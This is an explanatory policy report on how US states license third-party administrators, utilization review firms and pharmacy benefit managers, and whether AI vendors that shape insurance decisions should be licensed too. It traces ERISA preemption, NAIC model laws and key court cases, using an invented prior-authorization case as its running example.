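# Licensing Intermediaries That Make Consequential Decisions for Regulated Firms

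## Who decides for a regulated firm, and what a license requires

Many American companies pay outside firms to make important decisions about people. A health insurer may hire one company to settle claims and another to judge whether a treatment is necessary, and a small bank may buy its credit model from a software company. The insurer and the bank are regulated firms, meaning they already answer to a regulator for their decisions about people. The outside company is an intermediary if it makes those decisions or largely determines them. US states have licensed two kinds of intermediary in health insurance for decades. Third-party administrators (TPAs) collect premiums or settle claims for an insurer or an employer's health plan. Utilization review firms judge whether treatment is medically necessary, and so whether a plan will pay for it. AI vendors, which supply models or services whose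 output decides or strongly shapes such decisions, now do the same work, and lawmakers have to decide whether to license them too.

### An invented case

Suppose that Ellen Dunn, aged 58, has had a stroke, and her doctor wants her to spend three weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. Her employer buys its health insurance from Alder Health, which pays for such stays only if someone approves them beforehand. This form of utilization review is called prior authorization. Alder sends the request to Birch Review, a utilization review firm, which runs Dunn's records through a model supplied by Cedar AI. The model gives the stay a low score. A physician at Birch looks at the score and spends a few minutes on the file before agreeing with the result. Dunn receives a letter on Alder's letterhead refusing to cover the stay. Insurance law calls a utilization review decision to deny, reduce or end coverage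 an adverse determination.

Alder holds a state insurance license. Birch holds a utilization review license because Dunn's state requires one. Cedar holds no license for this work. The employer contracts with Alder, Alder with Birch, and Birch with Cedar. Dunn is a member of the plan Alder insures, but she has no contract with Birch or Cedar. Alder has no contract with Cedar either, and may not know whose model Birch uses.

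Dunn can appeal to Alder and then ask for an external review, in which an independent reviewer considers the refusal from scratch. She can also complain about Alder or Birch to the state insurance department, which has authority over both. If she complains about Cedar, the department has no file on the company and no license it could revoke.

Her position in court is worse. She can sue Alder for the cost of the stay, but federal law bars her from claiming for the harm caused by going without it. The same law is an obstacle to suing Birch. She may not know that Cedar exists. To win a suit against it, she would also have to persuade a court that a software supplier owed a duty of care to a patient it never dealt with, and prove that the score, rather than the physician's signature, kept her out of the hospital.

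### Why firms delegate, and what they lose sight of

Alder has ordinary reasons for hiring Birch, including cost. Insurers widely adopted review before and during treatment in the 1980s to control health care costs, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc* (1992), a federal appeals ruling on a refusal much like Dunn's. Employers still use review for that purpose. In KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), 10 percent of large firms offering health benefits had responded to projected cost increases by adding requirements such as prior authorization.

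Expertise and scale are also reasons to use an intermediary. Birch employs doctors and nurses who judge rehabilitation requests all day for many insurers, and few employers could justify keeping such a staff. The argument is stronger for AI, since a model costs a lot to build but little to run for one more client. Mike Clements, a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, said on a podcast that credit unions and smaller banks often rely on a vendor for AI models rather than develop their own, according to MeriTalk.

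The disadvantages of delegation fall mostly on people in Dunn's position. Unlike most customers, Dunn did not choose Birch or Cedar and cannot dismiss them. The employers who pay for the reviewing do not always watch it closely. In a KFF survey, 21 percent of firms with 200 or more workers did not know whether their largest plan had put more or fewer services under prior authorization than the year before. Patients can also mistake who is behind a decision. *Third-Party Administrators*, a chapter of the licensing handbook published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' body, describes a common example. An insurer sometimes only administers an employer's plan, but the patient's card carries a name like that of a well-known insurance company, so the patient thinks that company provides the coverage.

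A regulator may also be unable to examine an intermediary. Credit unions increasingly rely on technology companies for AI services. The National Credit Union Administration, their federal supervisor, can question a credit union about a model but has no authority to examine the company that built it. GAO had recommended that Congress consider granting that authority, but as of February 2025 Congress had not granted it.

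### Insured plans, self-funded plans and ERISA

How much of this a state can fix depends on who pays the claims. In an insured plan, the employer buys insurance and the insurer pays. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays and often hires a TPA to run the plan. KFF found that 71 percent of covered workers were in self-funded plans, ranging from 25 percent at firms with 10 to 199 workers to 85 percent at larger firms. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' plans of both kinds and overrides, or *preempts*, state laws that "relate to" them. According to NAIC's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act*, the law's saving clause leaves states free to regulate insurance, while its deemer clause stops them from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer. A state can therefore regulate Alder as the insurer of Dunn's plan. If her employer paid the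 claims and Alder were just the TPA, the state could not regulate the plan and would have only limited authority to take enforcement action against Alder.

*Corcoran* shows how preemption can affect a patient. Florence Corcoran worked for South Central Bell, a telephone company. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama administered the company's self-funded health plan, and United HealthCare did the utilization review under a separate agreement with Bell. In 1989 Corcoran's obstetrician ordered her into the hospital near the end of a high-risk pregnancy. United decided that she did not need hospital care and authorized ten hours a day of home nursing. The court record does not name who at United made that decision. Corcoran went home, and the fetus went into distress and died while no nurse was on duty.

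She and her husband sued under Louisiana law. United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for. The judges found that United had also made a medical decision, which had unusual force because a patient who knows beforehand that the plan will not pay is likely to give up the treatment. But they held that ERISA preempted the suit, since United had made the medical decision in the course of deciding benefits. They reasoned that if each state could apply its own liability standard, review would cost more and plans would have less money left for patients.

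The ruling left the Corcorans with "no remedy, state or federal", which the Fifth Circuit called troubling. If review firms are never liable for bad medical judgments, the judges wrote, the plans that hire them have less reason to look for a good one. The judges had no evidence on how review firms behaved with and without liability, but their argument about incentives is plausible, and it applies with little change to Birch's choice of Cedar. In a California case where ERISA did not apply, an appeals court had let a comparable suit go forward.

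Dunn's plan is insured, but this helps her less than one might expect. In 2004 the Supreme Court held unanimously that patients in employer plans could sue their health maintenance organizations only in federal court, where they can recover no more than the cost of the refused care, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Backs HMOs in Fight Over Patient Lawsuits* (2004). Dunn therefore cannot recover lost income or compensation for pain, which the Congressional Research Service's *ERISA Regulation of Health Plans* lists among the remedies that exist only under state law. If she had bought her policy herself, ERISA would not apply and state law might allow her both.

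In 2002, however, the Supreme Court upheld a state law giving patients a right to external review, because the law regulated insurance. Forty states had adopted such laws by the 2004 decision, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Holds That ERISA Preempts State Law Claims Against HMOs*, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 later extended external review to most self-funded plans. So Dunn can get the refusal reversed, perhaps weeks later, but she still has no claim for the harm the delay caused her.

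Insurance law is mostly state law, and states keep it roughly aligned by borrowing from NAIC model laws. A model law is a draft statute that binds nobody until a state enacts it. The NAIC develops one only if the subject needs a national minimum standard or uniformity among the states, and only if it will commit staff and regulators to promoting the model. If a subject doesn't meet these criteria, the NAIC can still issue a guideline, which it treats as a statement of best practice. A draft model law needs a two-thirds vote in the responsible committee and another among all the commissioners. The NAIC aims for a majority of states to adopt it within three years, with as few changes as possible. The NAIC's *Uniform Review Model Act*, on external review, defines an adverse determination as one made by the insurer "or its designee utilization review organization", so in a state that has enacted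 it, Dunn can challenge Birch's refusal just as if Alder had done the review.

### What each tool would do for Dunn

A license is permission that a company must hold before it does the work, and a regulator can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Texas licenses firms like Birch. An applicant there pays $2,150 for a first certificate and $545 for each renewal, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Utilization Review Agent (URA) Application*, and must have approval before it reviews anything. If a department in such a state found that Birch's physicians were signing off on Cedar's scores unread, it could require a change as a condition of renewal or bar Birch from working in the state. Dunn could make a complaint that Birch would have to take seriously, but she would not get her three weeks in the hospital or any money. License conditions differ by trade. TPA laws generally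 forbid an administrator to act without a written agreement with the insurer, and Tennessee reviews and approves those agreements before anyone uses them, according to National Law Review.

Registration means giving a regulator information and being entered on its list, usually without a judgment of fitness. If Cedar had to register, the department could identify Cedar and the firms it served, and could penalize it for failing to register, but could not reject it because the model was poor.

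A certificate or registration is in effect a license if the regulator can refuse it. The Texas Insurance Code's *Requirements for Certification* calls the document that review firms need a "certificate of registration", but the insurance commissioner cannot grant one to a firm that fails any requirement in the law or the Texas Department of Insurance's rules. Texas also has "registered" review agents, which are insurers and health maintenance organizations that review only their own members. They pay no fee, but according to the department's *Certified & Registered URAs*, they too need approval before they start.

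Accreditation is a private body's finding that a company meets that body's standards. Alder could require in its contract that Birch stay accredited, and the accreditor could withdraw its approval if Birch's reviews got worse. The insurance department has no part in this unless state law gives accreditation legal effect. Dunn has no part in it either, because the accreditor's customer is Birch.

A regulator can also have power to examine an intermediary that it has never licensed. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, when a bank has an outside company perform services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, the bank's regulator may regulate and examine that work "to the same extent" as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The bank must report the relationship within 30 days. A state insurance department with the same power could ask Cedar how the model had scored Dunn's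 request and compare the result with thousands of others. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reported that insurance regulators were bringing AI governance into their examinations, but a department that can examine only Alder has to rely on Alder's papers and contracts to learn about Cedar. An examination only provides information, so to change anything the regulator also needs an order it can issue to Cedar or a penalty it can impose on Alder.

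The remaining tool holds the delegating firm responsible instead of regulating the intermediary. For AI, this is deployer liability, which makes the firm that uses an AI system in its own decisions (the deployer) answer for the outcome, whoever built or ran the system. Alder is the deployer here because the decision whether to cover Dunn's stay is Alder's, even though Birch operates the model. States apply the same principle to human reviewers. A Maine rule published by Justia makes the insurer responsible for monitoring all utilization review carried out "by or on its behalf".

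This means the department has to show that the refusal broke the rules, but not whether the fault lay in Cedar's model or in the physician's few minutes with the file. Alder pays the penalty, which gives it a strong reason to take the matter up with Birch or find another review firm. Dunn also has a single company to pursue, the one named on her letter. But ERISA still limits what she can recover, and Alder can correct only the problems it can detect. Alder has no contract with Cedar, so it may have to rely on Birch's account of how the model works.

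The federal government combines these tools in Medicare Advantage, the program in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Under federal contract rules (eCFR), the insurer "maintains ultimate responsibility" for meeting its obligations, whatever it delegates. It must also get its contractors to agree that the Department of Health and Human Services may inspect their records and computer systems directly for ten years after the contract period or the completion of an audit. Each delegation contract must allow for revocation, or specify another remedy, if the government or the insurer finds the contractor's work unsatisfactory. A contractor can therefore lose an insurer's work even if it never held a license, but the revocation applies only to its work for that insurer.

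## 1974–2011: third-party administrators come under license

### How ERISA made work for administrators

ERISA gave employers a reason to fund their own health plans instead of buying insurance. States can require insurance policies to cover particular benefits, and employers that buy those policies pay for the required coverage. States cannot impose these requirements on self-funded plans, according to an American Medical Association brief. Masco Industries, a Michigan company with operations in eighteen states, funded its own plan, so its workers' benefits came under one federal law instead of the insurance laws of eighteen states.

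An employer that pays its own claims has to check each bill against the plan's terms, pay the hospital and answer workers' questions. Most hire someone to do this. Masco hired NGS American, whose main business was administering self-funded plans. Insurers also sell this service. When Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas runs an employer's self-funded plan, it processes the claims and decides what is medically necessary while the plan bears the cost, according to a 2016 Fifth Circuit opinion.

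The business became large. GAO (1995) estimated that ERISA health plans covered about 114 million people, about 44 million of them in self-funded plans. Larger employers did most of the self-funding. GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (2004) reported that, among workplaces offering coverage in 2001, about 12 percent of those at firms with fewer than 50 employees had a self-funded plan, compared with 58 percent at larger firms.

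A third-party administrator (TPA) holds other people's money but carries none of the insurance risk, so if it loses a premium or leaves a claim unpaid, the insurer, the employer or the patient bears the loss. Insurance departments had long checked that insurers kept enough money to pay claims, but a TPA was not an insurer and kept no reserves of its own.

### Missing premiums and sham plans

A firm with twelve workers cannot safely copy Masco, because a single premature birth could use up its whole health budget. Promoters offered to pool many small firms in one fund, which ERISA calls a multiple employer welfare arrangement (MEWA). Some promoters ran these pools honestly, but others took premiums without intending to pay many claims. GAO identified three periods when unauthorized health plans caused serious trouble: the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, the late 1980s to the early 1990s, and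 2000 onward.

Some pools failed without fraud. *Multiple Employer Welfare Arrangements* (Leibowitz, Damberg and Eyre, 1992), a study for the research organization RAND, found that the features that attracted price-sensitive firms to MEWAs also made the arrangements likely to fail. MEWAs accepted members without properly assessing how much care they would need.

The dishonest promoters told state regulators that the pool was an ERISA plan, so the state could not regulate it. An official quoted in the law review article *Multiple Employer Trust Regulation* complained that promoters used ERISA to play federal and state authorities off against each other. In 1983 Congress amended ERISA so that states could apply their insurance laws to these pools, even those that were genuine ERISA plans.

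Multiple employer welfare arrangements (MEWAs) continued to delay state regulators by arguing that ERISA preempted state insurance law. McDonald (1991), in *States Need More Department of Labor Help to Regulate Multiple Employer Welfare Arrangements*, reported to Congress on a GAO survey of insurance departments. Eighty percent of states said that MEWAs had argued preemption. Thirteen states had gone to court over it, and states won almost every time, but officials in one state said that fraudulent pools used the argument to gain time and collect more premiums. Over 70 percent of states could not find these pools until someone complained. States estimated that benefit claims left unpaid since 1988 came to at least $132 million and affected almost 400,000 workers and dependents. They had recovered $10 million. GAO's final report, *Employee Benefits* (1992), put unpaid claims at over $123 million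 for 1988 to 1990.

In the next, larger wave, from 2000 through 2002, federal and state officials found 144 unauthorized entities selling health coverage. These entities sold it to at least 15,000 employers, covered more than 200,000 policyholders and left at least $252 million in claims unpaid. Officials had recovered about 21 percent of that by 2003. GAO thought its totals were probably too low, because some states had no figures for some entities.

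One of the 144 was Employers Mutual, which opened in January 2001 under a name similar to that of a long-established Iowa insurer. One of its four principals allegedly set the premiums by averaging rates that insurers posted on the internet and then lowering the result. In ten months the company collected about $16.1 million from more than 22,000 policyholders. It paid about $4.8 million in medical claims and left more than $24 million unpaid. About $1.9 million went to the principals or their companies. Nevada ordered the company to stop in June 2001, but a state's order applies only within that state, and a federal court did not freeze the principals' assets until December.

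Employers Mutual hired an outside firm to process its claims. The firm quit in October 2001, partly because Employers Mutual had not paid it. Florida's insurance officials told GAO that unauthorized sellers relied on reinsurers and TPAs, licensed and unlicensed, to help defraud the public. In June 2003 the NAIC sent its members a model alert reminding TPAs and others not to support such schemes unwittingly.

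These totals count losses from companies that sold coverage without permission, not wrongdoing by licensed administrators. A license requirement has little effect on a promoter who never applies for one, but licensing can still expose a sham plan indirectly. If the honest firm that processes the plan's claims must give the regulator a list of its clients, an unfamiliar insurer on the list is a warning.

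### Who needs a license under the NAIC text

The NAIC adopted a model law on TPAs in 1977, during the first of these waves, last amended it in 2001, and replaced it with a guideline in 2011. Most of the guideline is printed with Gordon Ito's *Testimony on Senate Bill No. 2773, Relating to Third Party Administrators* (2018) in the Hawaii legislature's file for a hearing that year. Ito was the state's insurance commissioner. The drafters listed their main changes to the 2001 text, so readers can follow the law through both versions.

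The guideline treats companies as TPAs if they underwrite (accept applicants for coverage), collect premiums or settle claims for life, annuity, health or stop-loss coverage. Stop-loss insurance protects an employer with a self-funded plan against unusually large claims. The guideline exempts many groups from the TPA license requirement, including insurers licensed in the state for that kind of coverage, employers running their own plans, unions running plans for their members, and banks that pass on premiums with loan payments.

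The most important exemption covers the administration of a genuine employee benefit plan where ERISA displaces the state's insurance laws, as in NGS's work for Masco. Under the guideline, a firm that works only for self-funded plans, other than government and church plans, must still register with the commissioner every year, but it does not need the license required of a firm that settles claims for an insurer.

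Read literally, the 2001 model required every individual who adjusted life and health claims to be licensed as a TPA, though neither its drafters nor the states that adopted it had intended this. Under the 2011 text, only business entities can obtain a new license.

To get a license, a company files audited accounts for its last two years showing that its assets exceed its liabilities. It also describes its staffing and submits biographical affidavits for its directors, its main officers and anyone who owns 10 percent or more of it. The commissioner may refuse a company if it, or anyone responsible for running it, is not competent, trustworthy and financially responsible. A company licensed in its home state can get a nonresident license in another state by showing proof of that license, without repeating the full review.

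### What a licensed administrator must do

Suppose Alder Health, the insurer in Ellen Dunn's case, hires Elm Claims to collect its premiums and pay its claims. Elm must keep a copy of its written agreement with Alder for five years after the agreement ends. Delaware's regulation requires both parties to keep a copy. Some states also require firms to file these agreements with the regulator or report them, according to National Law Review.

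Elm must either pass on the premiums it collects immediately or deposit them promptly in a fiduciary account, meaning one it holds on behalf of others, at a federally insured bank. It may not pay claims from that account. It must first move the money to a separate claims account, which it may use only for listed purposes, such as paying valid claims and the cost of handling them. The separation makes it harder to hide a shortage by paying old claims with new premiums. The 2001 model also required the accounts to be in the insurer's name. According to the list of changes printed with Ito's *Testimony on Senate Bill No. 2773, S.D. 2* (2018), the guideline dropped this requirement as long as the TPA keeps claims money and premium money apart.

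A payment clause protects the customer if these rules fail. When a policyholder pays Elm, the law treats Alder as having received the money. When Alder sends Elm money for a claim, the law treats the claim as unpaid until the claimant receives it. If Elm loses the money in either case, Alder has to cover the loss and try to recover it from Elm.

Alder also remains responsible for the benefits, the premium rates, and the rules for accepting customers and paying claims, and it answers for Elm's acts even though Elm is licensed. If the two disagree about which of them owes a customer something, Alder must provide it. If Elm administers benefits for more than 100 of Alder's customers, Alder must review Elm's operations at least twice a year and carry out an on-site audit, at its own expense.

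Some states lack the audit rule. In 2015 an NAIC working group treated it as optional and proposed making it mandatory, according to the law firm Colodny Fass. The group also wanted the NAIC to make the audit a condition of accrediting state insurance departments.

Elm must keep complete records of its transactions for at least five years, and the commissioner may examine them. Elm's annual report names every insurer and employer it worked for, so the commissioner would see any unfamiliar client there. The commissioner must keep what Elm supplies confidential, and nobody can use it as evidence in a private lawsuit, so Dunn could not get Elm's file from the insurance department if she sued over an unpaid bill.

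The commissioner must act against a TPA whose finances are unsound, whose methods endanger the public, or which leaves a court judgment unpaid for 60 days. The commissioner may choose to act on other grounds, including refusing an examination, a manager's felony conviction, refusing without just cause to pay proper claims, and causing people to accept less than they are due or to hire a lawyer to get it. The penalties are suspension, revocation and fines. The commissioner can suspend an insolvent TPA at once and hold the hearing afterward. The 2011 text added a power to order an unlicensed administrator to stop.

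Most of these duties concern solvency, honesty and paperwork. The clause on refusing proper claims is the only ground for revocation that directly concerns how well a TPA decides claims, and it does not set an acceptable rate of error.

### Pay that depends on savings

The guideline also restricts how Alder may pay Elm. They may not make any agreement whose effect is to make Elm's pay "contingent upon savings effected in the payment of losses covered by the payor's obligations." The payor is the insurer or the employer that runs the plan, and losses are the claims it owes. Alder may base Elm's pay on premiums collected or on the number of claims processed.

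Suppose a hospital bills $10,000 for a covered operation. If Elm earns $15 for each claim it processes, it gains nothing by paying less. If Elm instead earns 10 percent of whatever it saves Alder, it makes $1,000 by refusing the whole bill. The rule forbids the second arrangement.

The exceptions are broad. A TPA may take performance-based pay for auditing hospital bills, for "managed care or related services", and for subrogation, which means recovering a claim's cost from someone else who is liable for it. Managed care commonly includes utilization review. On a natural reading, a TPA that may not take a share of the savings from refusing claims might still be allowed to take a share of the savings from refusing treatment in advance. The NAIC text does not define "managed care or related services", so a regulator could read it more narrowly.

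States word the rule differently. The Delaware Administrative Code's *Compensation to the Administrator* covers savings in the "adjustment, settlement and payment" of losses and excepts only auditing. Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Compensation to the third-party administrator* (2009), a TPA may also earn performance pay for negotiating claims with providers. If Elm persuaded the hospital to accept $7,000, Iowa would let it share in the $3,000, while Delaware's text gives it no clear permission to do so. Tennessee has the shortest rule. If an administrator settles claims, its pay may "in no way be contingent on claim experience", as worded in PocketLaw's *Administrator's Compensation Not Contingent on Claim Experience*. That covers a bonus for a year of low claims even if nobody can identify a claim on which the administrator saved money.

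The restriction applies to the contract, so a regulator can enforce it by reading the contract, without deciding whether any particular refusal was right. The restriction would not catch an administrator that refuses claims in order to keep a client who likes low costs.

### Why the 2011 text has two versions

The 1977 and 2001 texts dealt with life and health coverage. In 2011 the NAIC wanted to offer states a law that also covered workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Both 2011 versions include stop-loss insurance, but only Version 1 includes workers' compensation.

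Workers' compensation was difficult because states already regulated it heavily and in different ways. Many license the individuals who adjust these claims, and some have rules on how far an employer may take part in deciding them. A single text would have conflicted with some of these statutes, and the drafters wrote that they did not aim to change other laws. They offered Version 1 for states willing to reconcile the statutes and Version 2 for the rest.

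Version 1 also addresses the conflict of interest that would arise if an employer that pays for its workers' injuries decided their claims. It does not let a TPA hand those decisions to an insured employer, or let the employer get around the ban by licensing an affiliate as a TPA. If more than 30 percent of the claim costs under a TPA's contract with an insurer come from employees of the TPA or its affiliates, the state must approve the contract before it takes effect.

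States were under little pressure to adopt either version. The NAIC accredits state insurance departments, and Ito told Hawaii's legislators that accreditation can depend on adopting a model act but not a guideline. The drafters expected that a state without a practical problem to solve might treat the improvements as a low priority.

### One administrator, several bonds

Ito counted 19 states that required a license in 2018, 12 that required a certificate of registration, eight that required a certificate of authority and two that required either a license or registration. Nine did not regulate TPAs. By spring 2025 only Alabama, Colorado, New York and Virginia had no provision, according to the NAIC's *Third Party Administrator Licensure and Bond Requirements* (2025). Washington licenses TPAs only through its labor department. Application fees ranged from nothing in Massachusetts to $1,500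 in Minnesota.

The bonds differ much more. A bond is another company's guarantee to pay for certain losses, up to a fixed sum. A surety bond covers the administrator's failure to meet its obligations, and a fidelity bond covers dishonesty by its staff. The guideline requires a bond only from TPAs that run self-insured government or church plans, where no insurer is responsible for the claims. The bond must be $100,000 or 10 percent of the coverage they handle, whichever is greater. Many states require a bond from other TPAs too.

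Suppose Elm handles $3 million a year. Arkansas requires a flat $25,000 bond. Florida requires a bond of 10 percent of the funds handled, up to $500,000, so Elm needs $300,000 there. If Elm later handles $30 million a year, its Arkansas bond stays at $25,000, and its Florida bond rises to the $500,000 cap because 10 percent would be $3 million.

| State | Form of permission | Bond on $3 million a year | Bond on $30 million a year |
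|---|---|---|---|
| California | Certificate of registration | None | None |
| Arkansas | Certificate of registration | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Missouri | Certificate of authority | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Florida | Certificate of authority | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Connecticut | License | At least $500,000 | At least $500,000 |

*Calculated from the requirements listed by the NAIC.*

Because bond amounts are flat or capped, they cover a smaller share of the money as the administrator grows. Florida's maximum bond would have paid about 2 percent of the claims that Employers Mutual left unpaid. Bonds are better suited to covering losses from a dishonest clerk than losses from an administrator's collapse. Separate accounts and the insurer's duty to make good its administrator's failures do more to protect customers, but that duty does not help a self-funded plan, which has no insurer.

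### Hawaii, a late adopter

Hawaii was one of the nine states without a TPA law in 2018, when Ito's department proposed one based on the guideline. He argued that the law would protect consumers and make administrators more transparent. He did not name any administrator that had failed in Hawaii.

The main objections came from Hawaii-Western Management Group (HWMG), a small administrator owned by its employees. It supported licensing but wanted the bill to be closer to the NAIC guideline. The bill required a bond of $300,000, three times the guideline's minimum, and audited accounts, which HWMG did not have. It also required a license for each person who adjusted claims, and HWMG pointed out that insurers' own adjusters would not need one. HWMG worried that documents protected by attorney-client privilege would lose that protection once the commissioner held them. It also wanted the law to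 cover administrators of workers' compensation and annuity business, so that every administrator would face the same requirements.

The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Third Party Administrators* (2018) died in a conference committee that April, and its *Relating to Regulatory Authority of the Insurance Commissioner* (2019) also stalled. Hawaii eventually passed a law that now requires a license and a bond. The bond must be at least $100,000 in the first two-year licensing period, the amount HWMG had asked for, and at least $300,000 after that, the amount in the 2018 bill.

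### What the courts left to the states

Litigation over Texas's law showed how far a state could regulate administrators of self-funded plans. Texas required administrators to hold a certificate of authority and taxed them up to 1 percent of their fees. They also had to sign agreements with their client plans on terms the state set and get the plans' approval for their advertising. In *NGS American, Inc. v. Barnes* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas said the law had so many exemptions that it seemed to apply mainly to administrators of self-insured ERISA plans. The law also exempted firms that only did utilization review and made no discretionary decisions. In 1989 the same court had struck down an earlier Texas tax of 2.5 percent on administrators' fees, as applied to ERISA plans.

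NGS and Masco sued when Texas tried to enforce the new law against them. The state lost again on appeal to the Fifth Circuit in *NGS American, Incorporated v. Barnes* (1993). The first of its two arguments was that the law regulated insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. Under the Supreme Court's test at the time, such a law had to spread risk among policyholders. But Texas had said in its own brief that an administrator takes the insurer's place for every purpose except bearing risk. The judges replied that regulating a company that bears no risk cannot spread risk.

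Texas also argued that a mere licensing statute did not "relate to" ERISA plans. The judges disagreed because the law also let the commissioner review administrators' accounts and contracts, demand annual reports and examine their books. They contrasted it with a Kentucky law, upheld by a federal district court, that mostly required applicants to be at least 21, competent, trustworthy and financially responsible. On this reasoning, a state may screen administrators before they enter the trade but may not inspect their work for self-funded plans. Inspection makes a license useful after it is issued, so the ruling removed most of the license's value for the plans that use TPAs most.

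Texas could still enforce the law against administrators of plans outside ERISA, and against the non-ERISA business of firms that handled both kinds. The Self-Insurance Institute of America, a trade association, had won an order against the same tax, with refunds for its members. Texas appealed only the refunds and legal fees, and in 1995 the Fifth Circuit set both aside in *Self-Insurance Institute of America, Inc. v. Korioth*. Because the law still covered non-ERISA business, each administrator would first have to prove how much of its business was ERISA work, so the association could not claim refunds for all of them at once.

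Courts later became more tolerant of state taxes. In 2011 Michigan placed a 1 percent tax on paid health claims, which TPAs pay when the plan is self-insured. The Sixth Circuit upheld the tax in 2014 because the association challenging it had never explained how it changed the way anyone ran a plan, Business Insurance (2014) reported. In 2016 the Supreme Court held in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* that Vermont could not make a self-funded plan's administrator report its claims data to the state. The Court then sent the Michigan case back, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the tax again, according to National Law Review's *Preemption, Again*. So a state can tax an administrator's ERISA work more easily than it can collect information about that work.

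### Pharmacy benefit managers

Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) run prescription drug benefits for insurers and employers. They decide which pharmacies members can use and how much to pay those pharmacies. For years PBMs mostly operated outside the licensing of third-party administrators, and pharmacies complained that PBMs paid them less than the drugs cost. Arkansas passed a PBM licensing act in 2018, and many other states now license or register PBMs.

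The Supreme Court gave states more room to regulate pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) in *Rutledge v. PCMA* (2020). PCMA is the Pharmaceutical Care Management Association, the PBMs' trade association. The justices unanimously let Arkansas require PBMs to pay pharmacies at least what the pharmacies had paid for the drugs, even when the PBM worked for a self-funded plan. They reasoned that a state may raise a plan's costs as long as it does not dictate the plan's design.

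States and PBMs then disagreed about what counts as design. The business lobby TCJL argued in its brief *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* that a Texas bill went too far, partly because it regulated the accreditation standards PBMs set for pharmacies. TCJL said this interfered with the contract between a plan and its administrator. In 2021, however, the Eighth Circuit had let North Dakota limit such standards.

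Oklahoma's 2019 law went further than Arkansas's. It required PBMs to have pharmacies within set distances of their members and to admit any pharmacy that accepted their terms, and it barred them from offering members discounts for using preferred pharmacies. In *PCMA v. Mulready* (2023), the Tenth Circuit held that ERISA preempted these rules. The judges reasoned that a pharmacy network is part of a plan's design, and that employers need PBMs so much that regulating the PBM amounts to regulating the plan. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Oklahoma's appeal. The ruling left Oklahoma free to license PBMs, but it cannot use these network rules to protect members of self-funded ERISA plans.

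## 1985–2004: utilization review firms come under license

### Why employers bought outside review

In 1983, 14 percent of corporate health plans required approval before a non-emergency hospital admission. In a 1988 survey, 95 of 100 large firms had such a requirement. The surveys sampled different firms, but the change was clearly large and quick. Both figures appear in *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989), by an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body within the National Academy of Sciences.

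Employers were reacting to rising costs. Health care grew from 5.9 percent of US national output in 1965 to 11.1 percent in 1987. Between 1987 and 1988, the average cost of an employer's plan rose 14 percent for employers that bought insurance and 25 percent for those that paid claims themselves. Research had also persuaded many employers that doctors ordered a good deal of unnecessary care.

Insurers had long reviewed claims after treatment and refused to pay for care they judged unnecessary. These refusals were unpopular because the hospital was already owed money for the care. Reviewing care before treatment avoided this problem and seemed kinder than cutting every worker's benefits.

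The committee concluded that prior review had reduced hospital use, especially in groups that had used hospitals heavily. It was less sure that employers saved money overall, since they spent more on outpatient care and paid for the reviews. Some employers' costs grew more slowly for a while, then returned to the earlier trend.

### How a review worked

The committee illustrated a typical review with the example of a patient who needs her gallbladder removed. She calls a toll-free number, and a reviewer asks her surgeon whether she needs a hospital bed and for how long. The reviewer accepts the hospital stay but questions the plan to admit her two days before the operation. She lives in the same town and can have her tests as an outpatient, so the surgeon agrees to admit her on the day of the operation.

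After an emergency admission, the hospital typically had to notify the reviewer within one to three days. The reviewer then checked at intervals whether the patient still needed to be in the hospital. A patient who failed to get approval might have to pay a larger share of the bill.

The Institute of Medicine committee estimated that reviewers refused perhaps 1 to 2 percent of requests. Reviewers could also change a patient's care by persuading the doctor to ask for less.

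In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), the California Court of Appeal described the case of Lois Wickline, a woman in her forties who had surgery in January 1977 to replace part of a blocked artery. Medi-Cal, California's public insurance program for people with low incomes, had approved the operation and ten days in the hospital. Wickline needed two more operations that week, and her surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, asked for eight extra days.

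Medi-Cal's visiting nurse could approve a request but could not refuse or shorten it. She thought the eight days requested were too many and telephoned whichever Medi-Cal doctor was free. He was a general surgeon, and he allowed four days before seeing the request form. Wickline's illness was in her circulation, but he apparently did not consult any of Medi-Cal's blood vessel specialists. At trial he could not remember the case. Going by the form, he testified that he had seen no reported problem with her temperature, diet or bowels, and that she could walk with help.

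Wickline went home on January 21, protesting. Her leg turned gray and then blue, and she returned nine days later with a clot and an infection. Polonsky amputated the leg below the knee and then, when it did not heal, above the knee. He testified that she would have kept the leg if she had stayed the full eight days, but another of her surgeons disagreed.

A jury found for Wickline, but the appeals court reversed the verdict. All the medical witnesses had agreed that Polonsky's decision to discharge her met the standards of the time. All three of her doctors knew they could call Medi-Cal to ask for more days, and none did. The judges therefore treated the discharge as the doctors' decision and held that a doctor who gives in to a payer without protest remains responsible for the patient.

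The Wickline court also said that payers could be liable for bad decisions that resulted from "defects in the design or implementation" of their cost controls, for example if they arbitrarily ignored an appeal. Wickline received no damages, but the opinion gave doctors a reason to protest refusals and payers a reason to run a proper appeal process.

### What doctors and patients objected to

Doctors complained about paperwork and strangers second-guessing them. They often could not see the criteria behind a decision. Review firms kept their criteria private because competitors might copy them and doctors might learn which symptoms to report. The Institute of Medicine committee took both worries seriously but still thought firms should open their criteria to doctors, purchasers and patients. Polonsky testified that he had not asked again partly because he thought Medi-Cal's doctors put the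 state's interest ahead of the patient's welfare.

The sponsors of a 1989 Maine bill wrote that many patients did not know a review firm existed until they had to call an out-of-state number for approval. Doctors then had to give that firm confidential records, sometimes without a signed release from the patient.

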